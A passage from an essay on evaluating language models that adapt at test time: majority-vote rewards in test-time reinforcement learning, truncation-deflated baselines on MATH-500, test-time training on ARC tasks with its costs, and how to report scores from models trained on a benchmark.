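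However, training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, and of 64 responses ten say 5, two say 7 and the rest give 52 different wrong answers. The majority vote picks 5, but the 52 other wrong answers rightly get 0, so 81 per cent of the rewards are correct. If GRPO used all 64 responses, each 5 would get an advantage of about +2.3 and every other response, including the two correct ones, would get about −0.4, so training would push the model towards 5. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and proposes checking answers with tools. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal account of when these votes can be trusted.

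Some of the gains also come from an artificially low starting point. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest questions but 36.3 per cent of the medium ones, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, so the 3,072-token limit probably cut many of them off. After training, responses to these questions averaged 624 tokens and accuracy on them was 71.2 per cent. Earlier exposure to MATH-500 may also have contributed to the Qwen2.5 models' gains.

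Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, and found that training on majority-vote answers worked almost as well. They take this as a sign that their method is efficient. It could also mean that the true answers added little, since Shao and colleagues improved the same model's score even with random rewards.

The method is legitimate if the claim is that the procedure answers this batch of questions at this rate. Somebody with 500 unanswered questions may want exactly that. The score is not comparable with that of a model that saw each question once, so a fair report must disclose:

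- which questions the model adapted to, and whether its weights carried over from one question to the next;
- how many responses it generated per question. If an episode is one pass through the questions, the 80 episodes on AIME come to 5,120 responses to each;
- whether anybody used the true answers to choose settings or decide when to stop;
- what the original model scores with the same prompts, output limit and number of responses, including by majority vote;
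- what the adapted model scores on similar questions outside the batch.

Zuo and colleagues report that single attempts by the adapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat a majority vote of 64 attempts by the original model on every benchmark tested. They also adapted the model to one benchmark at a time and found that it improved on the others. Those improvements are better evidence of capability than the scores in the table. It would be cleaner to adapt the model to half of a new benchmark and report its score on the other half.

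### Adapting to the examples in a task

Adapting to the solved examples in an ARC task is part of the test. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes the main technique for doing this, test-time training. For each task, the system makes altered copies of the examples, fine-tunes a separate variant of the model on them, and then predicts the hidden answer, which is not used in the training.

Test-time training raised scores substantially. The winning score on the private tasks in the first ARC competition, in 2020, was about 20 per cent, and test-time training reached 53.5 per cent in 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The 2025 winner also used test-time training, with a model of 4 billion weights.

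Unlike the scores from test-time reinforcement learning, these results support a capability claim, because the system had to learn each private task from the examples that came with it. The claim applies to the model together with its adaptation procedure. The starting model alone might solve far fewer tasks.

Entrants should therefore describe the adaptation procedure, what the model was trained on beforehand, and whether anything it learned from one hidden task carried over to the next. They should also report the cost per task. Chollet and colleagues put this at $0.20 for the 2025 winner. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates $200 for an OpenAI system that scored 76 per cent on the first version of ARC, and $20,000 for a setting that scored 88 per cent. Competition entrants work under a fixed computing limit, so comparing scores alone would be unfair to them.

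### Are good tasks too scarce to hold back?

A particular benchmark does not have to remain a test. A developer who pays up to $2,000 for a task may object to leaving it out of training. That developer can train on the whole benchmark, report the resulting score as training performance, and use a different test to support any claim about new tasks. For example, MindsAI, a team in the 2024 ARC competition, trained its model on the public evaluation tasks and then competed on private ones.

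The other test can be fairly small. With 200 sealed tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to confirm a large improvement. At the prices Barber and Denain report, those tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000.

Leaving some tasks out of training may not reduce performance much either, as Wang and colleagues' results with a single training question suggest. However, agents learning unfamiliar software may benefit much more from additional tasks.

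A developer who has 1,000 tasks and can't get more could use cross-validation by training one model on each half of the tasks, testing each on the other half, and then training a final model on all the tasks. The two test scores estimate how well the training method works, but the final model itself goes untested. The two extra runs would cost about $2.4 million at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task, so buying a few hundred new test tasks would usually be cheaper.

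If a developer has trained a model on a benchmark, the report should say which tasks the developer used, how many attempts the model made at each, and which verifier set the reward. It should label the score as training performance and put it in a separate table from other models' held-out results.
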